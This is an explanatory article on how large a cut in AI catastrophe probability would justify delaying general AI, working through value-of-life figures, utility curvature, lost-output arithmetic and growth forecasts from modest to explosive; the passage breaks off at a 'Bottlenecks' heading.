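# How large a cut in catastrophe risk would justify delaying general AI

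## What is being compared, and in what units

General AI is AI that can do most cognitive work across fields. Its developers expect large gains from it, in income and perhaps in medicine. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, though he called for slower progress in the same essay. Many researchers warn that general AI could kill everyone or nearly everyone. The catastrophe probability is the chance that deploying it does so.

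Society can deploy general AI now, or it can wait N years and meanwhile keep using narrow AI, which is built for a limited task such as predicting protein structures. Waiting means giving up some economic growth and maybe some cures, but it may lower the probability of catastrophe. The break-even risk reduction is the drop in that probability, in percentage points, at which waiting and deploying now have the same expected value (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). Delay is worthwhile if it lowers the probability by more than that.

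The economic cost of a delay depends on how much growth it gives up. The growth uplift is the number of percentage points that AI adds to yearly economic growth. Narrow AI would still supply part of that uplift during the delay, and the share forgone is the fraction that is lost. If all AI together would add one point a year and narrow AI alone would add 0.4, the share forgone is 60 percent. The cost also depends on what happens after the delay. The economy may catch up to where it would have been, or it may only return to the same growth rate from a lower base, which leaves a lasting gap, a shortfall in income that remains after the delay ends. Forecasts of the uplift differ enormously. Some economists take seriously the possibility of explosive growth, which commonly means 30 percent a year or more. The Stanford economist Charles Jones, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), works with a milder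 10 percent, still five times the roughly 2 percent that the United States has averaged for 150 years.

### Proposals to slow down in late 2026

On November 19, 2026, three members of the US House of Representatives, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) focuses on safety requirements and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. The draft also contains a clause, quoted in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), that would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Two rival bills in Congress would let the government block dangerous models but do not directly address the pace of development. Most of the SAFE AI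 Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

AI laboratories have also begun to discuss pace. Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones. On the same day, Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, published *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), which favours continuing to build while limiting how capable superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, would go much further and delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look*.

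These waits range from two weeks to more than a decade. None of the proposals sets its cutoff exactly between general and narrow AI, but all of them would delay capability to lower risk, so a break-even figure applies to each.

### What a delay has to change

The case for delay depends on how much waiting would reduce the probability of catastrophe, though arguments about delay often start from how dangerous AI is. Amodei (2026) makes a related point in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objecting that people imagine building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster, when developers and governments can change the size of the risk. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 30 percent and expects it still to be 30 percent in five years has little reason to wait. Someone who puts it at 3 percent and expects five years of safety work to bring it down to 1 percent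 has a two-point reduction to weigh against the downsides of delay. The starting probability does limit the possible reduction, since a 3 percent risk cannot fall by more than three points. But besides a published probability of catastrophe, the comparison requires an estimate of how waiting would change that probability, which is much harder to make.

A fall in risk can be stated in percentage points or as a share of the starting risk. A drop from 10 percent to 9 percent is one percentage point, or a tenth of the starting risk. Cutting a 1 percent risk by a tenth lowers it by only 0.1 percentage points and saves a tenth as many expected lives. Economists' papers are easy to misread on this point. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, supposes that if everyone spent 1 percent more on safety, the probability of extinction would fall by at least 0.01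 percent. The formula beside that sentence shows that this means 0.01 percent of the probability itself, so a fall of that size would take a 1 percent risk to 0.9999 percent. A reader who took the figure as percentage points would overstate the effect a hundredfold. The break-even risk reduction is always in percentage points.

Delaying general AI also differs from never deploying it. A person with 40 years to live who waits five years for some benefit still enjoys it for 35, while a permanent ban takes away all 40. Jones's 2023 paper is about whether to use the technology at all and when to stop. That line of work yields a risk cutoff, the highest one-time catastrophe probability at which deploying AI still beats never deploying it. A delay gives up far less than a ban, so a much smaller fall in risk can justify it. Even if the cutoff is, say, 5 percent, a delay may therefore be worthwhile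 when the risk is below 5 percent. Most of the people now calling for a slower pace want to postpone AI rather than ban it. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but still wants it to slow. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, would let the limits on superintelligence rise as confidence in safety grows, as Landymore reported in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026).

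A delay is worth much less if it only postpones the danger. Suppose general AI carries the same 1% risk of catastrophe whether it arrives now or in five years. Waiting doesn't reduce that risk, but it gives everyone five years in which the risk can't kill them, which is worth a hundredth of five years, or about 18 days of life per person. Removing the risk altogether would be worth a hundredth of 40 years, or nearly five months, to someone with 40 years left. Jones's 2025 model applies the same principle. It assumes that a catastrophe would come after ten years, when a 40-year-old has 30 years left to lose instead of 40, so the value of the life at stake drops from $10 million to $7.5 million.

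So the value of a delay depends mainly on what people do with the time. Anthropic said its six weeks were for improving the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its makers intend. A delay in which nobody did such work would postpone the risk without reducing it.

Some models also state the danger as a hazard rate, the chance per month or year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. A hazard rate of 1 percent a year adds up to a chance of about one in three over 40 years. Mistaking it for a one-time risk of 1 percent would understate the 40-year risk by a factor of about 33. Jones uses this rate as an illustration in *The A.I. Dilemma* and describes the number as made up.

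### Putting a price on a risk of death

Comparing lost income with deaths from a catastrophe requires putting a dollar value on deaths. Economists use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people or governments give up for small cuts in the risk of death, scaled to one expected death avoided. In US policy it is about $10 million. At that value, a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk of death. A hundred people facing the same risk would together pay $10 million and, on average, prevent one death among them. The figure is an average over small risks to people who can't be identified in advance, so it shouldn't be read as the amount someone would accept in exchange for certain death.

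Jones argues that a payment of $100,000 is reasonable, even though it exceeds annual US output per person of about $85,000, because it protects the whole of a remaining life, perhaps 40 years or more. Jones adds that if the danger arises once in the next 10 to 20 years, people could spread the cost at 5 to 10 percent of income a year. This argument seems fair for a 1 percent risk. For a 10 percent risk, the same calculation gives $1 million per person, which most people could never raise, so simple multiplication becomes less reliable as the risk grows.

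Dollars are an awkward unit when incomes may change by a factor of two or more. A better unit is a year of consumption, the amount an average person consumes in a year. In the US, that was about $56,000 in 2023. If an average remaining life is worth $10 million, it is worth about 180 years of consumption, and one percentage point of catastrophe probability is worth 1.8 years. A delay that cost the average person 0.18 years of consumption, or about $10,000, would break even if it cut the probability of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point.

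Someone with 40 years left can value them at 180 years of consumption because people value being alive well above what they spend while alive. Each year of life is then worth about 4.5 years of consumption.

The figure 6 also appears often in this literature and looks inconsistent with both. It comes from Jones (2023), who starts from the same $10 million and 40 years, making a year of life worth $250,000, but divides by consumption of about $40,000 instead of $56,000.

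| | Consumption of $56,000 a year | Consumption of $40,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining life, worth $10 million | about 180 years of consumption | 250 years of consumption |
| One year of life, worth $250,000 | about 4.5 years of consumption | about 6 years of consumption |

Either column works on its own, but mixing them can overstate the value of life. For example, forty years at 6 times $56,000 comes to $13.4 million, a third more than both papers assume.

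These prices cover only what people now alive would pay for their own survival. Jones's 2025 baseline gives no weight to future generations, and any positive weight would raise the value of avoiding extinction, which would lower the break-even figure. The prices are also American, although a catastrophe or a worldwide delay would affect everyone.

### Why the tenth doubling is worth less than the first

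An extra $10,000 a year changes a poor person's life more than a rich person's. Economists capture this with utility, a number for how good a given level of consumption is for the person who has it. The risk aversion coefficient, written γ (gamma), determines how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. In the form that Jones uses, yearly utility at consumption *c* is

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or u(c) = ū + log c when γ is 1.

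The constant ū sets how much better it is to be alive than dead, with death valued at zero. The value of an extra dollar is proportional to 1/c^γ, where c is a person's consumption. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to that person if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth as much if γ is 3.

The difference becomes stark for large gains. If today's average consumption is set at 1 and a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption today, ū must be 6 when γ is 1 and 7 when γ is 2.

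| Consumption (today = 1) | Yearly utility, γ = 1 | Yearly utility, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 10.6 | 6.99 |
| Without limit | Without limit | Approaches 7 |

If γ is 2, even unlimited wealth would make a year of life only one sixth better than it is now, so nobody with such preferences would run a large risk of death to get it. If γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility, without limit, so big gambles can look attractive.

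The value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption at the person's current level, also rises with wealth. Jones calculates that consumption must grow 55-fold for this value to rise from 6 to 10 if γ is 1, but by only 57 percent if γ is 2. By the same formula, someone on half the average American's consumption values a year of life at 5.3 times their own yearly consumption if γ is 1, and 2.5 times if γ is 2. Poorer people could therefore reasonably accept more risk for growth than richer people would, which makes it hard to give a single answer for the whole world.

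γ hardly matters for small gains. A 3 percent rise in consumption is worth 2.96 percent of a year's consumption when γ is 1 and 2.91 percent when γ is 2, so a calculation about modest growth can ignore γ. Jones sets γ to 2 in the 2025 paper.

### What stays fixed

The comparison holds three further things constant, and each could move the answer.

The same discount rate, which sets how much less later benefits count than earlier ones, applies to lives and income. Jones multiplies by 0.99 for each year of waiting, so a benefit 40 years off counts for about two thirds of the same benefit today. At 0.97 it would count for less than a third, and both a lasting income gap and the later years of people's lives would count for less.

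The comparison assumes a single decision-maker who can enforce the delay on everyone able to build general AI. Real developers cannot do this. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company that waited alone for longer than its lead could lose that lead without making the world any safer, which is why the AI Futures Project's plan for 2040 relies on a verified slowdown by both the United States and China.

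The comparison assumes that other dangers, such as nuclear war and pandemics, stay equally likely. Jones would include these risks in the discount rate and expects them to make little difference as long as they are small. But general AI might reduce or worsen them, and some economists have suggested that faster growth could be safer if it carried humanity through a dangerous period more quickly.

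## The basic calculation from lost output

The break-even risk reduction is the cost of a delay divided by the value of the lives that a catastrophe would end. The formula and the worked figures below are this reference's own arithmetic, and published work supplies the inputs. The steps are:

1. Choose the growth uplift, *a*, in percentage points a year.
2. Choose the share forgone, *f*.
3. Choose the length of the delay, *N*, in years.
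4. Add up the consumption that an average person loses because of the delay. Call this *L* and express it in years of consumption.
5. Divide *L* by *V*, the value of an average person's remaining life in the same unit, which is about 180.

The division follows from setting the two options equal. Let p₀ be the probability of catastrophe if developers deploy general AI now, and p₁ the probability if they deploy it after the delay. Deploying now gives an average person an expected value of (1 − p₀)V. Waiting gives (1 − p₁)V − L. These are equal when (p₀ − p₁)V = L, so

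break-even risk reduction = p₀ − p₁ = L / V.

The starting probability drops out of the formula, though a delay cannot break even if L/V is larger than that probability.

To find L, suppose the delay lowers growth by f·a points every year. Income is then f·a percent below its old path after one year, twice that after two years, and f·a·N percent below it at the end. The average shortfall during the delay is half the final one, and it lasts N years. If output returns to its old path as soon as the delay ends, the total is

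L ≈ f·a·N² / 2.

This assumes that consumption falls in the same proportion as output.

### A ten-year delay, worked through

This example assumes an uplift of 0.5 percentage points, the difference between the 2.5 percent growth that the median respondent expects in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) and the usual baseline forecast of 2.0 percent. It also assumes that the share forgone is one half, an illustrative guess, and that the delay lasts ten years.

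Growth is then 0.25 percentage points lower each year, and after ten years income is 2.5 percent below where it would have been. The shortfall averages 1.25 percent over the decade, which adds up to 12.5 percent of one year's consumption, so L is 0.125. With annual consumption of $56,000 per person, this is $7,000 per person over the decade.

Dividing 0.125 by 180 gives about 0.0007, or 0.07 percentage points. Dividing $7,000 by the $10 million value of a statistical life gives the same answer. On these assumptions, a ten-year delay would break even if it lowered the probability of catastrophe from, say, 5 percent to 4.93 percent.

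If output doesn't catch up and the 2.5 percent gap lasts another 30 years after the delay ends, the loss grows by 30 × 0.025 = 0.75 years of consumption. The total becomes 0.875 years, or $49,000 per person, which is seven times the loss when output does catch up. The break-even cut in risk rises to about 0.5 percentage points.

These totals give a loss 40 years from now the same weight as a loss today. V comes from what people pay now to stay alive, so it already reflects any discounting of their own later years. Discounting the lost consumption too, by Jones's factor of 0.99 a year, would reduce the lasting-gap loss to 0.70 years and the break-even to 0.39 points. A factor of 0.97 would reduce the break-even to 0.26 points. The catch-up figure hardly changes at 0.99, because all its losses come within ten years.

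### Whether output catches up

The answer depends partly on how general AI raises output. If it gives a one-time boost, for example by automating a fixed set of tasks, an economy that adopted it ten years late would get the same boost ten years late and catch up. If it instead raises the growth rate permanently, perhaps by speeding up research, the delayed economy would follow the same path but remain years behind.

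AI development may also make up lost time after a pause, because a laboratory can resume with more computing power than it had when it stopped, provided the supply of chips keeps growing. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a laboratory whose computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, it would take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at almost everything. By Gan's formula, a 12-month pause at the start of that period would delay the second milestone by only about five months.

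That result requires computing power to grow as fast during the pause as it would have otherwise. Companies that couldn't sell general AI might build fewer data centres, although demand for narrow AI would sustain some of the investment. Gan also notes that rushing to catch up after a pause could add risk, if risk rises more than proportionally with the speed of progress. The fast catch-up that limits lost output could therefore also make a delay less effective at reducing risk.

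Other technologies provide little evidence that progress would fully catch up after a delay. *Overhang* is unused capacity that builds up during a halt and allows faster progress afterwards. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that it is uncommon. Land speed records showed a partial overhang that did not last. The US navy may have shown something similar between the world wars, but the navies of the other great powers did not. These cases are an imperfect guide to AI, since very little effort goes into a technology that has stopped completely, while a delay of general AI would leave engineers and chips at work on narrow AI. *Cruxes for overhang*, also on LessWrong, places AI "somewhere in the middle" between resuming at the old rate and catching up fully.

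Even a full catch-up would take time, because firms must install new systems and reorganise around them. If the 2.5 percent gap closed steadily over ten years, the loss would double to 0.25 years of consumption and the break-even would be 0.14 points. If half the gap closed at once and the other half lasted 30 years, the break-even would be 0.28 points. Figures in this range seem more realistic than either extreme.

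### How the cost grows with the delay

The loss is proportional to the growth uplift and to the share forgone. Raising the uplift from 0.5 to 2 points quadruples the break-even, and raising the share forgone from one half to the whole doubles it. The effect of the delay's length depends on whether output catches up. The table keeps the uplift at 0.5 points and the share forgone at one half. In its lasting-gap columns, the shortfall continues until 40 years after the delay starts.

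| Length of delay | Loss per person, output catches up | Break-even (percentage points) | Loss per person, lasting gap | Break-even (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $70 | 0.0007 | $5,500 | 0.05 |
| 5 years | $1,750 | 0.02 | $26,000 | 0.26 |
| 10 years | $7,000 | 0.07 | $49,000 | 0.49 |
| 20 years | $28,000 | 0.28 | $84,000 | 0.83 |

When output catches up, the loss grows with the square of the delay, because a longer delay makes the final shortfall larger and lets losses add up over more years. Doubling the delay therefore quadruples the loss, and short delays cost very little. Anthropic's pause in pretraining lasted six weeks, and a delay of that length to all general AI would cost about $1 per person.

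If the gap in output lasts, the same six weeks would cost about $650. The early part of a delay then costs the most, because the income lost in it stays lost for longest. Doubling the delay from 10 years to 20 raises the total cost by about 70 percent. Whether output catches up therefore matters much more to the case for a short delay than to the case for a long one.

The square rule also assumes that the share forgone stays the same throughout. Narrow AI might supply nearly all of the uplift at first but a smaller share later, because general AI would have improved. If the share forgone rose steadily from zero to one half over the ten years, the loss in the catch-up case would be about $2,300 instead of $7,000.

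### Running the calculation backwards

The formula also gives the largest loss of output worth accepting for a claimed risk reduction. That loss is the risk reduction multiplied by V, so a cut of one percentage point justifies losing up to 1.8 years of consumption.

The loss of 1.8 years of consumption is easier to judge as lost growth. Over a ten-year delay, it equals giving up 3.6 percentage points of growth every year if output then catches up, or about 0.5 points if the gap lasts another 30 years. If the delay forgoes half of the growth uplift from general AI, the uplift would have to exceed 7.2 points in the first case, or about 1 point in the second, before the delay stopped being worthwhile. Someone who accepts the one-point risk reduction but rejects the delay on economic grounds has to forecast an uplift at least that large.

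In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley make a similar calculation for US government spending. They define a catastrophe more broadly, as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. With a world population below 9 billion, an American's chance of dying in one is at least five in nine. Cutting the probability of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would save at least 181,500 American lives on average. They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, for a total of $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7 percent a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.

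That is about $2,000 per American, while L/V with the standard inputs would justify spending $10,000 for the same cut. At $2,000, a delay costing $7,000 would have to lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.36 percentage points to break even, about five times the basic figure. This is a harsh test, because Shulman and Thornley assume that people pay all the costs at the start and get the whole benefit ten years later, whereas the costs of a delay would build up gradually. With the inputs they consider more reasonable, $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate, the required cut is 0.14 points.

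### Where the shortcut fails

L/V works best when the loss is a few percent of income and the risk reduction is well under one percentage point. Its failure is easiest to spot when growth rates are large, because the final shortfall, f·a·N, is then too large to treat as a small change. In Jones's case of 10 percent growth, the uplift is 8 percentage points. If narrow AI supplied none of it, the shortfall after ten years would be 80 percent by simple addition, and the economy with general AI would be more than twice as large as the one without it. In such cases, L/V overstates the cost of the delay if γ is above 1.

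When the calculation starts from a risk and solves for the acceptable sacrifice, the simple estimate is too high if the sacrifice is large. In *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths*, Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020) asked how much of one year's consumption Americans should be willing to give up to avoid the pandemic's deaths. They first multiplied a death rate of 0.81 percent by 14.5 years of life lost per victim and by 6 years of consumption per year of life, which gave 70.5 percent. But each further cut in consumption hurts more than the one before, and accounting for this with γ at 2 lowered the answer to 41 percent. With a death rate of 0.44 percent, the same correction lowered it from 38 percent to 28 percent.

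When γ is 2, their correction replaces the simple answer x with x/(1 + x). This barely changes a 2 percent sacrifice, but it reduces a 40 percent one to about 29 percent. The correction matters less for a delay, which spreads the lost output over many years, than for a pandemic, where people make the whole sacrifice at once.

V becomes unreliable for large changes in risk because people have limited money to spend on avoiding them. The Cato Institute reports an estimate by the economist James Hammitt that a person would pay $990 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death but only $9,210, less than ten times as much, to avoid a 1 in 1,000 risk. If L/V is several percentage points, the true break-even is probably higher than L/V.

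L/V can err in the other direction. It requires too large a cut in risk when the starting risk is high and the economic loss is small, because it leaves out the years that people gain when a delay merely postpones a catastrophe. Ten years of life are worth about 45 years of consumption, so with a starting risk of 1 percent the extra time is worth 0.45 years of consumption. That exceeds the 0.125 years lost in the catch-up case, so the delay would be worthwhile even if the risk didn't fall. In the lasting-gap case, the extra time would lower the required risk reduction from 0.49 percentage points to 0.31.

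Health gains are a reason not to delay, and output statistics mostly miss them. If general AI would help cure diseases, waiting would mean losing lives as well as income. If a year of life is valued at 4.5 years of consumption, losing one month of life expectancy is equivalent to losing 0.375 years of consumption, three times the output loss in the catch-up case. Even a modest effect on medicine can therefore outweigh all the lost output in the basic calculation, which would make the output-only figure much too low.

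The value of life also varies between sources and countries, though for the United States this makes little difference. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, since updated) puts the value at $14.2 million for 2025. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal consumption expenditures per capita* (2026) puts average consumption that year at $61,285, so V would be about 230. The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* gives $8.5 million in 2022 dollars, which makes V about 160. Between these two values of V, the catch-up break-even ranges from 0.05 to 0.08 points.

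The break-even may differ much more in poorer countries. *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe, 2019) starts from a US value of life of 160 times yearly income. Its preferred method gives 48 times income in a country where income is $5,000 a person, and 21 times where it is $1,000. If V fell in the same proportion, the 0.07-point break-even would rise to 0.23 points in the first country and 0.53 in the second. The OECD instead recommends assuming that the value of life rises in proportion to income. V would then be the same everywhere, and so would the break-even for a given percentage loss of income.

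The loss and the value of life must be measured for the same people. Dividing the American loss of $7,000 by the OECD's world average of $2.7 million per life would give 0.26 percentage points, but the average person in the world consumes far less than the average American and so would lose far fewer dollars.

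## Choosing the growth figure: modest and explosive forecasts

*The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) lists forecasts that AI will add anywhere from 0.1 to 30 percentage points to yearly growth over the next decade. The output lost in a delay is 300 times as large under the highest forecast as under the lowest.

Much of the gap comes from method. Economists who add up savings on individual tasks usually forecast about a percentage point a year, and often much less, while those who treat AI as a new kind of worker, which firms can copy and use for research, often forecast ten points or more. The first group also mostly considers tools like the language models of 2023, while the second assumes AI that does a large share of all human work, which is closer to general AI.

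### Adding up savings on tasks

A small saving in one part of the economy raises total productivity by the size of the saving multiplied by that part's share of output. Economists call this Hulten's theorem, and Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applies a version of it to AI. The calculation has three inputs, the first two of which appear in Walsh's *A new look at the economics of AI*:

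1. About 20 percent of tasks in the US economy are exposed to AI, meaning that AI could do them or help with them.
2. Firms could profitably use AI for roughly 23 percent of those tasks within ten years, which comes to 4.6 percent of the economy.
3. AI lowers the cost of each of those tasks by about 15 percent. Trials of AI tools typically find larger savings, around 25 percent, but they measure labour, which is only part of a task's cost.

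Multiplying 0.20 by 0.23 by 0.15 gives 0.007, a productivity gain of 0.7 percent over ten years, or 0.07 percent a year.

That figure is for total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Higher productivity also attracts investment, which raises output further. Acemoglu therefore expects AI to raise GDP by about 1.1 percent over the ten years, and by 1.8 percent at most. The growth uplift to use is about 0.1 percentage points a year. Multiplying a forecast for total factor productivity by 1.5 gives a rough forecast for GDP.

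Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, applies Acemoglu's method for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania. Both economists use the same ratings of how much of each task AI could do. The middle category, scored 0.5 on the raters' scale, covers tasks of which AI could do 50 to 90 percent. Acemoglu read that score as 50 percent and left the category out. Arnon included it at 70 percent, which raised the exposed share of the economy from 20 percent to 40 percent. Arnon projects that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035, adding 0.15 percentage points to growth each year.

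Economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimate larger gains than Acemoglu because they assume that AI saves more on each task and is used more widely. In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues assume a 30 percent gain on each task and apply it to capital as well as labour, since a worker who finishes sooner also frees up a computer and a desk. They expect 30 to 60 percent of American firms to use AI in core work by 2034. Using a 30 percent gain and 60 percent adoption in Acemoglu's multiplication, instead of 15 and 23 percent, raises the result from 0.7 percent to 3.6 percent. They also count more tasks as exposed to AI and include investment, and estimate that AI will add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the United States. Labour productivity in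 the G7 countries grew by 0.6 percent a year from 2014 to 2023, according to the blog Conversable Economist.

In *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*, Goldman Sachs economists think AI could automate about 25 percent of work tasks in advanced economies, which would add 1.5 percentage points a year to US productivity growth if adoption became widespread over ten years. Yet they raise their forecast of US GDP growth by only 0.4 points by 2034. One reason is that their forecasts already include gains from new technology, so adding the full 1.5 points would count some of those gains twice. They also expect underlying productivity growth to slow. But a slowdown that would happen without AI doesn't reduce AI's contribution, which a delay would still forgo. The right increase to use in the break-even calculation is therefore probably between 0.4 and 1.5 points.

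Task-based estimates leave out some of the effects that would matter most with general AI. Arnon's estimate excludes new products and any effect of AI on innovation. Acemoglu accepts that AI would add much more if it could do a larger share of tasks or make new discoveries, which is what developers of general AI are trying to achieve.

### Asking people for a forecast

The survey *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which supplied the 0.5-point uplift in the worked example, ran from October 2025 to February 2026. It covered 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy organisations, 38 forecasters with strong track records and 401 members of the public. The median economist expected growth of 2.5 percent a year both in 2025–29 and in the late 2040s. In two long-run forecasts from other sources, growth slows to 1.3 or 1.6 percent by the late 2040s, so the implied uplift rises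 to about one point.

The survey also covered a scenario of rapid AI progress, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Economists gave it a 14 percent chance on average. Their median growth forecast for this scenario was 3.3 percent in 2025–29 and 3.5 percent by the late 2040s, with a range of 1 to 7 percent. AI experts expected 5.3 percent by the late 2040s.

The forecasts for rapid progress suit a decision about general AI better than the overall median, which mostly reflects futures in which AI is less capable. In those futures, general AI would pose little danger and delaying it would sacrifice little. Since the catastrophe probability assumes that developers deploy general AI, the growth forecast should too. The economists' forecasts for rapid progress imply an uplift of about 1.3 points at first and about 2 by the late 2040s.

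Economists who expected modest growth from very capable AI noted that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and that shortages of energy and chips could slow AI in the same way. They also mentioned trade wars, ageing populations and lower immigration. These would reduce growth with or without AI, so they lower the total forecast but not the uplift from AI. If respondents were more pessimistic about them than official forecasters were, subtracting an official baseline from the survey's median understates that uplift.

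A median also hides the possibility of very fast growth, while the break-even calculation depends on the average over all outcomes. Even a 2 percent chance of 30 percent growth, 28 points above trend, would add 0.56 points to the average uplift, more than doubling the survey's figure. Counting extra income as worth less to richer people would shrink that contribution considerably.

The survey is an imperfect guide to expert opinion. Only about 3 percent of the experts invited completed it, perhaps because it took eight hours on average, and they answered before most of the AI progress of 2026. Newer evidence about capabilities might not reduce their disagreement about long-run growth much, though. The researchers found that this disagreement came mainly from different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from when it would arrive.

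### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) extends the task-based method to much more capable AI. Co-author Charles Jones also wrote the papers on AI risk that supply many of the inputs used here. The Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's research institute, published the paper in September. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how large people expect AI's benefits to be, but the authors write that the views are their own, and they assign no probabilities to the scenarios.

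| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of the work in those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where firms use AI | 35% | 57% | more than 100% |
| GDP compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32.4% higher |
| Growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

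Growth without AI would be 2 percent, so AI adds 0.4, 3.4 or 13.4 percentage points in the final year, depending on the scenario. Growth in that year is unusually fast. In the extreme scenario, GDP in 2030 is 40 percent higher than in mid-2026. That is about 10 percent growth a year, of which AI adds about 8 points on average. In the substantial scenario, AI adds an average of about 2 points a year.

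The results depend on how easily the economy can add capital. In the extreme scenario, GDP is 21 percent higher than without AI if capital is scarce and 43 percent higher if it is unlimited. The model excludes catastrophes, political conflict and financial crises. It also excludes some of the ways AI research could speed up further automation, as well as rapid advances in robotics, which is largely why it stops at 2030. These last two omissions make the extreme scenario less extreme than it could be.

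These GDP figures also overstate what households would lose from a short delay, because the break-even calculation assumes that consumption moves in step with output. By 2030 the extreme scenario has 56 percent more capital than an economy without AI. Capital in the model is normally worth about 3.5 years of output, so the extra capital is worth about two years of output. The total additional GDP by then is much smaller. While the capital is being built, households have to fund the difference by consuming less, or foreign investors have to fund it by lending.

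Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults in August 2026 what AI would be able to do by 2030, how widely people would use it and how much time it would save. In their model, the typical answers imply growth of 5.3 percent. But when members of the public forecast growth directly in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, their median was 2.4 percent for 2025–29. The surveys differ in timing and wording, but the gap suggests many people either haven't worked out what their expectations of AI imply for growth or don't believe such gains would reach the whole economy.

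### The case for explosive growth

The argument for growth of 30 percent a year begins with the supply of workers. The US labour force grows by about a third of a percent a year. If AI can do a worker's job, firms can run as many copies of it as they have chips for, so the effective workforce can grow as fast as companies can make chips and improve software.

Reinvestment then allows growth to continue. Adding machines without adding people to run them normally brings smaller and smaller gains. But if the machines also do the workers' jobs, doubling them can double output, and the owners can spend part of that output on more machines. For example, if a dollar's worth of AI equipment produced a dollar of output each year and its owners reinvested a third, the stock of equipment would grow by a third every year, before wear and tear.

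AI could also speed up research. Everyone can use a new idea at once, and the number of people available to look for ideas has always limited how quickly they arrive. AI systems that do research would remove that limit. But ideas become harder to find as knowledge grows, so research has to expand just to maintain the pace of discovery. Korinek and colleagues estimate that a lasting 1 percent increase in research effort eventually produces about 0.35 percent more ideas. For research to accelerate by itself, those extra ideas would have to raise research effort by at least another 1 percent. In an economy of human workers, they would raise it by only about 0.35 percent, and the effect would fade. The increase could be large enough if new ideas also made these AI systems cheaper and more numerous.

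Korinek and colleagues' model can't produce that acceleration, because physical work still limits research and the model leaves out some of the feedback from research to automation. They describe their estimate of the research effect as probably a lower bound, and contrast their model with a 2026 paper by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, in which research-driven growth becomes explosive. Anton Korinek is an author of both papers, so the different results come from different assumptions about the research loop.

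The research group Epoch AI built a model called GATE around copying and reinvestment. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that growth in the model can exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks, and that growth above 30 percent requires automating around 50 to 70 percent of tasks. They also added three obstacles: developers who capture only part of the value they create, investors who are unsure how far automation can go, and workers who never move to new tasks. With these obstacles and 40 percent of tasks automated, growth was still 12 percent a year, about as fast as East Asian economies grew at their peak in the 20th century.

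GATE's forecasts for specific years are much less convincing. Its standard settings give growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely. The same settings imply that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025. Potlogea and Ho can't fully explain why actual investment is so much lower. They conclude only that nobody should be very confident that explosive growth will or won't happen.

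### Bottlenecks

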